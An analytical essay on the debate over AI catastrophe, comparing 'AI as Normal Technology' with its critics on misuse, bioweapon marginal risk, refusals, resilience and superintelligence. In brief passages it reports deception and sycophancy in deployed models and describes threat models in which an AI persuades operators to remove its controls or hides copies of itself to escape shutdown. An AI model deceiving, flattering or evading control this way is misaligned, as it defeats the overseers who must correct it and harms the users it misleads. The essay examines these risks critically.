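*AI as Normal Technology* uses self-driving cars as its main recent example. Of the four companies it compares, Waymo is by reputation the most cautious and also leads in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper argues that safety helped cause success. Four companies are too few to establish that, though losing its licence is a clear enough reason for Cruise to have fallen behind. As a counterexample, the paper cites social media companies, which compete by making their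 recommendation software ever more aggressive. Regulators have done little about this, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the software causes. An AI product whose failures are as hard to trace could go uncorrected for the same reason.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have less reason to risk accidents by racing each other, because a country that uses unsafe AI mostly harms itself. It notes that the world had an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. The comparison is helpful, but fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders, and a fault in software used worldwide would cross them faster.

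Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a government might accept danger at home to help its AI industry win, but in April 2025 they saw no sign of this. The next month Trump signed the nuclear power orders that Guerra and Khlaaf criticise. The orders don't contradict the essay, because they concern power plants rather than the hasty use of AI, but they do show that the US government was willing to consider more risk to its own citizens for the sake of the AI race.

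Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a cause for concern, but they leave it out of their analysis because much of it is secret and armies compete differently from companies. This excludes the targeting systems used in Gaza and any computer that might replace an officer like Stanislav Petrov in judging nuclear warnings. Their remedies also look weakest in these cases, because no regulator can revoke an army's licence and the people an army kills by mistake are usually in another country.

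### Misuse and the phishing email

AI companies mostly try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never work well, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts that the model does not have.

They illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to trick somebody into giving up a password. An attacker targeting a large company might use AI to search social media for its employees, pick out those who have posted personal details, and write each of them a friendly message that mentions those details. The attacker would then log in with any passwords the employees sent back. A sales team could make nearly all the same requests, and the criminal plan exists only in the attacker's program, which sends the model one task at a time. To avoid helping the attacker, the model would have to refuse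 to write any persuasive email to a stranger, which would make it useless for marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving a model the user's other messages or search history, even though it could then judge requests better, because this breaks the principle of least privilege and creates a store of private data that could be stolen. They want the main defences downstream of the model, where an attack has to arrive. Against phishing, these are email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. These work whether a person or a machine wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control the purchase of materials and screen orders. They don't oppose training models to refuse, which they say deters casual attackers.

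Phishing suits the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" unusually well, because a request to write an email looks innocent. A request for help making a particular virus more contagious reveals much more about the user's intent, since few people have a good reason to ask. A determined attacker can still split the work into harmless-looking questions, but doing so requires a knowledge of biology that the novices people worry about may lack.

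A successful phishing email also does far less harm than the release of a dangerous virus. Suppose that three independent barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts, so that 1 in 1,000 gets through. Out of a million phishing emails, 1,000 succeed, and the victims' banks can cover most of the losses. With ten attempts to release a dangerous virus, the same barriers leave about a 1 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If AI enabled more people to try, and the number of attempts rose to 100, the chance would be nearly 10 percent. If the model refused to help half of those people, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that refusals are worth having even if they stop only some people, when a single success would be a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that refusals should not be the main defence.

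### Marginal risk

A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had helped develop a method for judging this kind of danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) covers models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. It examines marginal risk, the risk that such a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Unlike uplift, marginal risk also accounts for defences, because extra help for an attacker adds little danger if existing defences stop him anyway.

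*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, lists the method's six steps. For a biological weapon, an analyst would:

1. specify the threat, such as a lone novice with access to a laboratory who wants to grow a known virus;
2. estimate how far the novice could get without an open model, using textbooks and the internet;
3. list the defences that already exist, such as companies that check orders for dangerous DNA;
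4. produce evidence of what the model adds, ideally from a trial in which some novices have it and others don't;
5. work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier researchers often disagreed because they covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. They concluded that the existing research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was not good enough to say how large the marginal risk was, which is no reason to think it is small.

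The 2025 essay is more confident than the 2024 paper. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risk of biological weapons "is real" and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk any more than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online. This implies that the marginal risk is small, which the 2024 paper had found too little evidence to determine. A chatbot can also troubleshoot a failed experiment, which a web page can't. Their other reason is sounder, that anyone who makes a virus needs materials and equipment, so restricting them works wherever the advice came from. But more attempts may require stronger restrictions than governments now have.

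The method's result also depends on the starting point. If the analyst compares each new model only with the last one, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Suppose each of ten successive models improves a novice's chances of success by 20 percent over the one before. By the tenth, the novice is about six times as likely to succeed as at the start. The analyst would see this increase by comparing the tenth model with the tools of 2022 rather than with the ninth model.

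### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call a risk speculative when more research might show that the true risk is zero, and they give the asteroid YR4 as an example. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2 percent reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, which later observations overcame. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, better measurements can't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on things that people have not done yet.

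Under this definition, a speculative risk can still be large or important. Astronomers tracked YR4 to find out whether a speculative risk was real. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the label to misalignment but never to biological weapons.

*ai is not normal technology* disputes the classification and argues that AI risk is more like nuclear war, because it depends on billions of choices about how to use AI and on what hostile people do with it. Each side seems right about part of the problem. Researchers can investigate whether a training method produces hidden goals, much as astronomers can measure an orbit, but they can't find out in a laboratory whether a company or army will put such a model in charge of something important.

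Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would discover that an AI system misbehaves long before trusting it with more responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This assumes that organisations test systems before relying on them, which the sepsis program and the armies that used translation models with poor Arabic give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

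Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that did much better might persuade its operators to remove its controls. The LessWrong reply cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, out-argued people in most one-to-one debates. That result is some evidence against the prediction, although winning a debate is easier than persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar objection to Google DeepMind's persuasion tests, in which participants had little to lose.

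*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, rejects the whole approach. The team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about what it cannot do will no longer matter. If that happens, the tests and controls Narayanan and Kapoor describe might all fail at once.

Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors nonetheless wrote an essay together for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that current methods will keep producing misaligned systems that tests often fail to detect. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical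 systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if a company kept it secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, but they take the possibility seriously enough to want precautions now. The remaining dispute is over whether those precautions would hold against much more capable machines. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect every control except alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their framework would have failed if AI that could do virtually everything people do arrived within the next decade. None of the essay's eleven points is about biological weapons, and cyberattacks come up only as something that defenders can use AI to resist. The two sides might have agreed more easily on these dangers, since neither requires a forecast about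 superhuman machines.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor include work done in advance to make a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to hurt anyone. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download.

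*AI as Normal Technology* gives several reasons for preferring resilience to limits on who can build capable models. Many organisations already know how to build them, and the cost keeps falling, so limits would need ever stricter enforcement. Criminals would ignore licensing rules. If only a few companies could build models, most products would depend on the same ones and share their faults, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used it. And if a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have no other defence ready.

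"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects estimating the probability of disaster as a way to settle the matter. An insurer can count past car crashes and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The paper favours measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. This is a good way to choose the first measures. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide whether to spend more on protecting hospital computers or on screening DNA orders, and it can't do so without some judgement about which attack is likelier or worse.

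Most of the measures that *AI as Normal Technology* recommends, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful even if a superintelligence were coming. The paper acknowledges an exception for measures that encourage open models, which spread the means of defence but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Its doubts about superintelligence therefore also affect how it would deal with an engineered virus. An open model that helps a public laboratory screen for dangerous DNA is also available to a poisoner, who can remove its training to refuse harmful requests, and its maker can't withdraw it.

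### Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he had seen about AI. He was less sure about its treatment of danger, and asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. He wrote that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

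Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later, in May 2026, with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change employment slowly but thinks it could quickly become dangerous in many fields, such as hacking and biology. AI seems abnormal to him because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, and he thinks this could justify extraordinary rules banning the sale of some products.

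Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. A hospital that wants to use AI must train its staff, change its routines and get legal approval, but a criminal who wants to attack the hospital can start immediately. The slow spread of AI through the economy therefore offers no protection against misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their case about misuse never depended on it. Their case depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

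*Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) reports another reason why attackers can move first. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes useful. To replace a worker, it must get things right almost every time, but to be a serious threat as a hacker, it might need to succeed only half the time. An attacker with even odds against each of five unrelated targets has a 97 percent chance of breaking into at least one. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay explained slow adoption partly by the gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably, but while that gap protects jobs, it does very little to protect computers from attack.

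Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be "at real risk", because many are poorly defended now. If enough of them failed together, the result would be a catastrophe, even without superintelligence.

### The lessons of encryption and bug-finding

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restrictions on AI by citing the US government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government feared that encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, would help criminals hide from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a backdoor to let officials read messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption software. Courts and later governments removed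 the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The story shows that a government can badly underestimate the value of a technology it wants to restrict. It is a weaker guide to hacking tools or virology, because encryption mainly protects whoever uses it. Officials feared losing the ability to read messages, and nobody thought encryption could shut down a power station.

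Automated bug-finding is a closer match. Programs called fuzzers feed software strange inputs until it fails, and they find flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but Kapoor and Narayanan say defenders gained more because they had better access to their own software and money to test it. They think language models build on tools that were already far beyond unaided human ability, and they ask why this improvement should need extraordinary rules when fuzzers did not.

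One possible answer is that a fuzzer only finds the flaw. Somebody then has to write code to exploit it and get through the rest of the network, and AI systems were learning to do some of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that, for a while during earlier changes, worms spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Security then improved through rewards for people who reported flaws, better operating systems and faster repairs. A company could recover from a lost day's sales and learn from it, but an attack that stopped ventilators could kill patients.

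"AI as Normal Technology" applies the same reasoning to biology. Governments could make each practical step towards a biological weapon harder now by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

The comparison with software fails if the attacker succeeds, because a company can send every customer a fix within days of finding a flaw, but a government has no quick way to make its population immune to a new virus. Defenders in biology therefore depend more on stopping the attack before it begins, and restricting the most helpful models is one way to do that.

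*ai is not normal technology* uses biology as its main example of a catastrophe that needs no autonomous machine. It argues that AI need only lower the skill required to design and make a pathogen, and that leading models already give meaningful help. It wrongly accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating every catastrophic risk as a rogue AI problem, since they had discussed bioterrorism separately and called the danger real. It makes a better point in objecting that they treat AI-assisted bioterrorism as an old problem with old remedies, when a world in which many people could make such a weapon would be very different from one in which a few could. The reply accepts that their recommendations about resilience may still hold.

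### Whether resilience can arrive in time

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models are at most a few months behind the best ones that companies keep to themselves, so they conclude that restrictions can provide only a few months of delay. They also explain why governments have not already built resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They think accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the US federal government bad at all three. The recent federal action they mention on cyber risks is a letter from members of Congress recommending better coordination.

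Suppose restrictions delay a hacking tool by three months and hospitals need three years to repair their systems. The hospitals would be exposed for 36 months without the restrictions and 33 with them. On these invented figures, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a delay is a poor substitute for the repairs. Thompson would still have reason to worry, because a policy of resilience doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital has carried it out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They and Thompson may therefore disagree less about the next few months than about the next ten years.

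People who work on computer security give mixed evidence on whether AI has so far helped attackers or defenders more. Joshua Saxe, who started the Meta team that tested the hacking abilities of the company's most advanced models, discussed this in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* in September 2026. According to the programme's notes, he explained why AI had favoured defenders up to then, by helping them fix bugs in bulk and watch their networks, and how states would adapt open models into cyber weapons worth billions of dollars.

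That same month, after AI agents had broken into real systems during company tests, Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers during a model's development and testing. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own, and they think it plausible that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders. They ask for similar investment in defences against biological risks and military AI, which their first essay had left out.

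Narayanan and Kapoor still think the best approach is to identify particular dangers and defend against each one, and they dispute that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They also argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods, and that the hard part is turning a break-in into money. If so, better hacking tools may increase ordinary crime less than people fear. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to black out a city rather than make money.

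## Does the claim assume that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is near, but they call AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk. These views are consistent because Narayanan and Kapoor judge each danger separately. A critic who answers every warning about AI by claiming that doom and hype are one myth must also assume that all the dangers depend on superintelligence, and such critics usually leave that assumption unstated.

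### The missing premise

The critics don't number the steps of their argument, but the version about a shared false belief goes roughly like this:

1. Doomers and boosters both believe that superintelligence is near.
2. That belief is unfounded.
3. The doomers' warnings rest on that belief.
4. Therefore, the doomers' warnings give no good reason to expect a catastrophe.

The conclusion covers only warnings that depend on superintelligence. To also dismiss a warning about a home-made virus or a misread radar signal, the critic must add a premise missing from the list: that every warning of an AI catastrophe rests on the belief that superintelligence is near.

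Even then, the argument would show only that nobody has yet given a good reason for alarm. Someone who fears a gas leak because of a dream has no good reason to be afraid, but there may still be a leak.

The claim needs the premise that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, which is false. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and co-authors, describes two ways people think AI might cause human extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, for example if AI made biological weapons easier to build. The second is AI systems adopting goals contrary to human interests, and only this one typically assumes AGI or superintelligence. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the distinction for themselves.

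The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) treats superintelligence, like genetic engineering and geoengineering, as one case of a recurring problem in which science gives people more power to damage the world. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join Harvard as a professor of public policy, is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence, but he told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause in AI development. He fears that a handful of companies will wield extremely powerful AI and weaken the public. A critic who expects AI to stay weak could reject that warning too, but not the 2022 warning about a drug-design program, because the program had already proposed 40,000 chemical weapons.

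Some warnings about weapons do depend on the disputed belief. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, lists biological weapons and drone swarms among the challenges that very rapid progress in AI would bring. Readers who don't expect progress that fast can discount that forecast, but they would still have to consider what existing models can do.

### Which charges need the premise

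Becker says that doom and hype both rest on a false belief in superintelligence, so anyone who used his argument against all AI warnings would also have to assume that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Bender and Hanna could use a broader premise, that every warning of an AI catastrophe overrates what AI can do. That would cover warnings about a home-made virus as well as superintelligence, but not Khlaaf's warnings about unreliable weapons systems, since she thinks AI works less well than its sellers claim.

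Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the premise that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, because they assess accidents and misuse separately. The Metaviews newsletter's objection to ranking minds by intelligence doesn't depend on it either. A person can reject that ranking and still find that a chatbot can correctly explain why an experiment failed.

The charge of distraction works without the premise too, since officials could neglect wrongful arrests whether they were busy with superintelligence or with anthrax.

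Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes a version of the charge about shared origins. It argues that the doomers inspired the creation of OpenAI and other laboratories whose technology they now fear by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. If so, their strategy was bad, but their forecast could still be right.

The critics therefore face a trade-off. They can call almost any warning a distraction, suspect in its origins or self-interested, but none of these charges shows that the warning is false. The charge of a shared false belief can undermine a warning only if the warning depends on that belief.

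### Assertion, definition and omission

A writer can introduce the premise that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by stating it, by defining doom so narrowly that it excludes other dangers, or by leaving those dangers out while drawing a conclusion about AI as a whole.

It is hard to find a critic who says that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and several deny it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a 2026 essay that quotes Bender with approval, equates doom with hype in passing, remarking that boosters and doomers "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". But the writer also warns that malign actors could use AI to disrupt the internet, spread disinformation and perhaps even build biological weapons, though the last might be hard in practice, and states plainly that none of these risks requires an AI powerful enough to displace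 or eliminate humanity.

The essay on hype and panic in New Lines Magazine likewise grants that AI brings "serious dangers". In their guide for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor present resilience as their answer to "potentially catastrophic risks". Khlaaf and her co-authors, like Gebru and Torres, warn about unreliable systems that companies already sell. Schneier and Sanders attribute the concern about terrorist weapons to a different faction from the doomsayers. Vinsel asks critics to check vendors' claims, which requires no position on superintelligence. Becker wants people to worry about the misuse of existing AI, among other things, and Hao's charge that doomers and boomers both want control doesn't assume that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

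An essay published by the Social Science Research Council is the clearest case of a critic building superintelligence into the definition of AI doom. Its writer introduces the doomer scenario through the "Singularity", the moment when digital systems surpass human intelligence, and compares it with older prophecies of apocalypse. The writer infers from this resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy than for what they reveal about old, buried fears. But governments build sea walls even though people have told stories about great floods for thousands of years. An official who applied the writer's reasoning to every AI warning would ignore a laboratory trial because its subject resembled a myth.

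Bender and Hanna also define doom narrowly, as machines with minds of their own killing everyone. They don't conclude that AI is otherwise harmless, and their book opens with targeting software in Gaza and fatal car crashes. Their definition doesn't assume that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, but anyone who uses their case against doom to answer a warning about something else does assume it.

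Omission is harder to judge, because no short text covers everything. The DAIR statement of 2023 mentions neither weapons nor attacks on infrastructure, but Gebru and her co-authors were answering one letter and didn't claim to list every danger. The podcast on Google DeepMind's tests is a clearer example. Bender and Alkhatib skipped the cybersecurity results, but Bender extended her verdict on the tests they had discussed to the evaluations they had skipped, calling those "equally baseless".

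A writer can also openly argue only against superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker seems to have done this in his exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems but not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will eventually surpass people. The first half of Pinker's argument doesn't weaken the case for worrying about misuse, because a poisoner needs only a mechanism that is good at his particular problem. The second half weakens it a little, because the poisoner also has to do experiments.

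### Doom and normality as package deals

Readers may supply the missing premise themselves, because they usually encounter these views as a package. Sigal Samuel (2025) describes this experience in her Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She had been reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everybody. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 percent. Soares told her "above 95 percent" and objected to the word "risk" because it made the outcome sound uncertain.

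Samuel also read the "normalist" camp, which holds that society can adapt to AI as it did to electricity. Trained in philosophy, she expected to weigh the two arguments against each other, but she could hardly take both seriously at once, and compared them to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She concluded that each was a worldview, whose assumptions, evidence, ways of predicting and values interlock, so that a faulty part is hard to see from outside. She recommends breaking each worldview into its parts. The Vox newsletter that introduced her essay, *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, adds that the best view may be neither of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of her description, since they write in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

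Her advice works well on the doomers' own case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI models rather than build them, so nobody fully understands how the models solve problems. Samuel illustrates this with chatbots that flattered some users into delusions. Nobody had trained them to do that, and they kept flattering people after the companies tried to stop them. These accidents have already happened, and a reader can take them seriously while rejecting everything Yudkowsky says about superintelligence.

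Samuel writes that normalists believe "nothing truly catastrophic will happen" with safety research and the right regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of normalism, are less reassuring. They want resilience because something catastrophic might happen. A reader who found Yudkowsky absurd and adopted normalism as Samuel describes it would be less worried about catastrophe than Narayanan and Kapoor are.

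### If the critics mean only rogue machines

A critic can reply that the argument was only about extinction by a rogue machine. The argument then doesn't need to assume that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, but it also doesn't apply to warnings about hacking, or even to every warning of extinction. For example, people who feared an engineered virus could sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on extinction risk from AI without believing in superintelligence.

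Critics who address the rogue-AI scenario directly often argue that people would have several chances to stop it. Swoboda and his co-authors call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its shortest version is Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". The computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors made the argument at greater length in Noema magazine in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until machines ran the whole economy, and that people could change course at many points before then.

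Swoboda and his co-authors answer that a superintelligence could manipulate people, hack into facilities and hide copies of itself, so any checkpoint after its creation would come too late. This conclusion follows largely from their definition of superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, including persuasion. They think stopping before anyone builds one is more promising, but they point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

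The checkpoints are different when the AI is not superintelligent. People can switch off a faulty program that can't resist, but they can't recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Richards and his co-authors accepted that a machine in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill very large numbers of people, and they thought people should do everything possible to stop governments from building such systems. They could therefore argue against the claim that AI will cause extinction and still worry about AI in weapons.

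### How much doubt carries over

A more careful critic can argue that people who exaggerate what future machines will be able to do may also exaggerate what present ones can do. This is reasonable, especially when the same company makes both claims. A critic who thinks a company has overstated how much its model helps people cause harm should lower the estimate, but would need further evidence to lower it to zero.

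Suppose ten people a year try to make and release a dangerous virus. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. On average, one person succeeds every ten years, which works out to 1,000 deaths a year. A company then warns that its model triples each person's chance, which would add 2,000 deaths a year. A critic concludes that the model multiplies the chance by only 1.5. That is a large correction, but by the critic's own estimate the model still adds 500 deaths a year.

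Risk here means the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, which is one of four meanings the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh lists in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the table, only the chance of success without AI changes, while the ten attempts, the 10,000 deaths and the factor of 1.5 stay the same.

| Chance of success without AI | Time between successes without AI | Time between successes with AI | Extra deaths a year |
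|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 years | 6 years 8 months | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years | 667 years | 5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 years | about 67,000 years | 0.05 |

In the first row, the factor of 1.5 would justify an expensive safeguard. In the last row, the same factor adds one death every 20 years on average, and almost any hospital could make better use of the money. These averages can mislead, because even in the first row most years would have no deaths and a bad year would have 10,000.

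Three complications could change these results:

- If the model also encouraged twice as many people to try, the extra deaths in the first row would rise from 500 to 2,000 a year.
- If making the virus took four separate steps and the model made success at each one 1.5 times as likely, the overall chance would rise about fivefold.
- If better screening of DNA orders stopped a third of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it would exactly cancel a factor of 1.5.

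The factor of 1.5 also wouldn't work if AI raised a novice's chance of success from zero to 1 percent, because any multiple of zero is zero. An analyst therefore needs to know the chance of success with and without AI, not just the ratio between them. All of these figures are invented, but people could argue about the real ones without mentioning superintelligence.

### "People, not AI, do the harm"

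Some critics reply with what Swoboda and his co-authors call the Argument from Human Frailty. They say that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice or what the computer scientist Noel Sharkey called "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". They conclude that because society already has good reasons to correct these failings, it needn't spend much on studying how an AI might take over.

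Swoboda and his co-authors object that careless decisions might be hard to identify. Several groups of researchers could each act sensibly, and the danger might arise only when somebody combined their results. A defender can call that combination careless too, but harm from any technology can be traced to some human failing, so the observation isn't useful. Finding out which failings matter might also require studying takeover scenarios, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

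Anyone who makes this reply about misuse concedes the point in dispute. A poisoner needs both malice and the means, and a government can often do more about the means. Pharmacists lock up poisons, for example, whereas nobody knows how to abolish malice. In any case, the argument's defenders consider misuse more pressing than a machine that seeks power. Swoboda and his co-authors cite the example of a rogue political actor from Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

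### "Thousands of deaths are not extinction"

Critics can also point out that a disaster that kills thousands would not end humanity, which is a fair correction to anyone who calls every AI accident existential. But governments prepare for floods and epidemics whether or not they threaten human survival.

Kasirzadeh argues that smaller disasters could add up to an existential one. In the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a stronger society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

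She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and AI surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Private laboratories with little expertise are using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots break out among people who no longer trust what they are told. Governments are too busy with trouble at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

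The two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads. A single superintelligence would damage nearly every part of society. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many separate AI systems each damage one part, and the damage spreads to connected parts, as when a blackout causes a banking crisis. Each failure also leaves people less able to deal with the next.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that none was as interconnected as the modern world, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but trade and daily life recovered, so it gives little support to the idea that the collapse would be permanent.

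Her scenario also requires many things to go wrong together, and she doesn't estimate how likely that is. She sees no inherent reason to find it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis, but that won't persuade readers who think superintelligence is a fantasy. She also allows a weaker version, where the accumulated harm is catastrophic rather than existential. That is much easier to accept, since hospitals, banks and power companies already depend on one another, and a long failure in one could kill many people by disrupting the others.

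Critics who call talk of AI doom a distraction have a particular reason to consider her argument, because the manipulation and loss of trust in her scenario resemble the harms that DAIR listed in 2023. If she is right, reducing those harms also makes a catastrophe less likely, and the two camps have less to compete over than they think. She wants regulators in each sector to track how such harms combine, and she also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI.

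### Motive and truth

The charge of self-interest can apply to any warning, whether it concerns superintelligence or a stolen password. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* argues that OpenAI describes its products in frightening terms as part of its marketing strategy: "The paranoia is the marketing." It quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that scaring customers is no problem when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

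A commercial motive may explain why a company warns about AI, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. A locksmith who says a lock is weak wants to sell a better one, but the lock may still be weak. The customer should ask how likely the locksmith would be to say the same about a good lock.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. A company would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because the warning helps sales. After hearing the company's warning, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 13 percent. Now suppose an engineer who would lose her job by speaking out would warn about it 40 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. Her warning alone should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 47 percent. The company's motive makes its warning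 very weak evidence of danger, but the warning still isn't evidence of safety.

In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, the writer reasoned this way and raised their estimate of the risk of disaster because they could not easily accuse one man of the biases they suspected in others. By September 2026 there were more such warnings. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations over safety or mass statements from leading AI companies since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That September, a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic with a warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligence, which would be an odd thing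 to say to promote the company. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that OpenAI then held back its latest model over safety concerns, which meant giving up at least some immediate sales.

These cases make it harder to believe that every warning is a sales pitch, but they don't show that the people giving the warnings are right. The 1,100 signatures are not 1,100 independent judgements, because the signatories work for a few companies, read much of the same research and talk to one another. The Prospect essay criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. An engineer who knows a great deal about a model may know very little about how hard it is to grow a virus.

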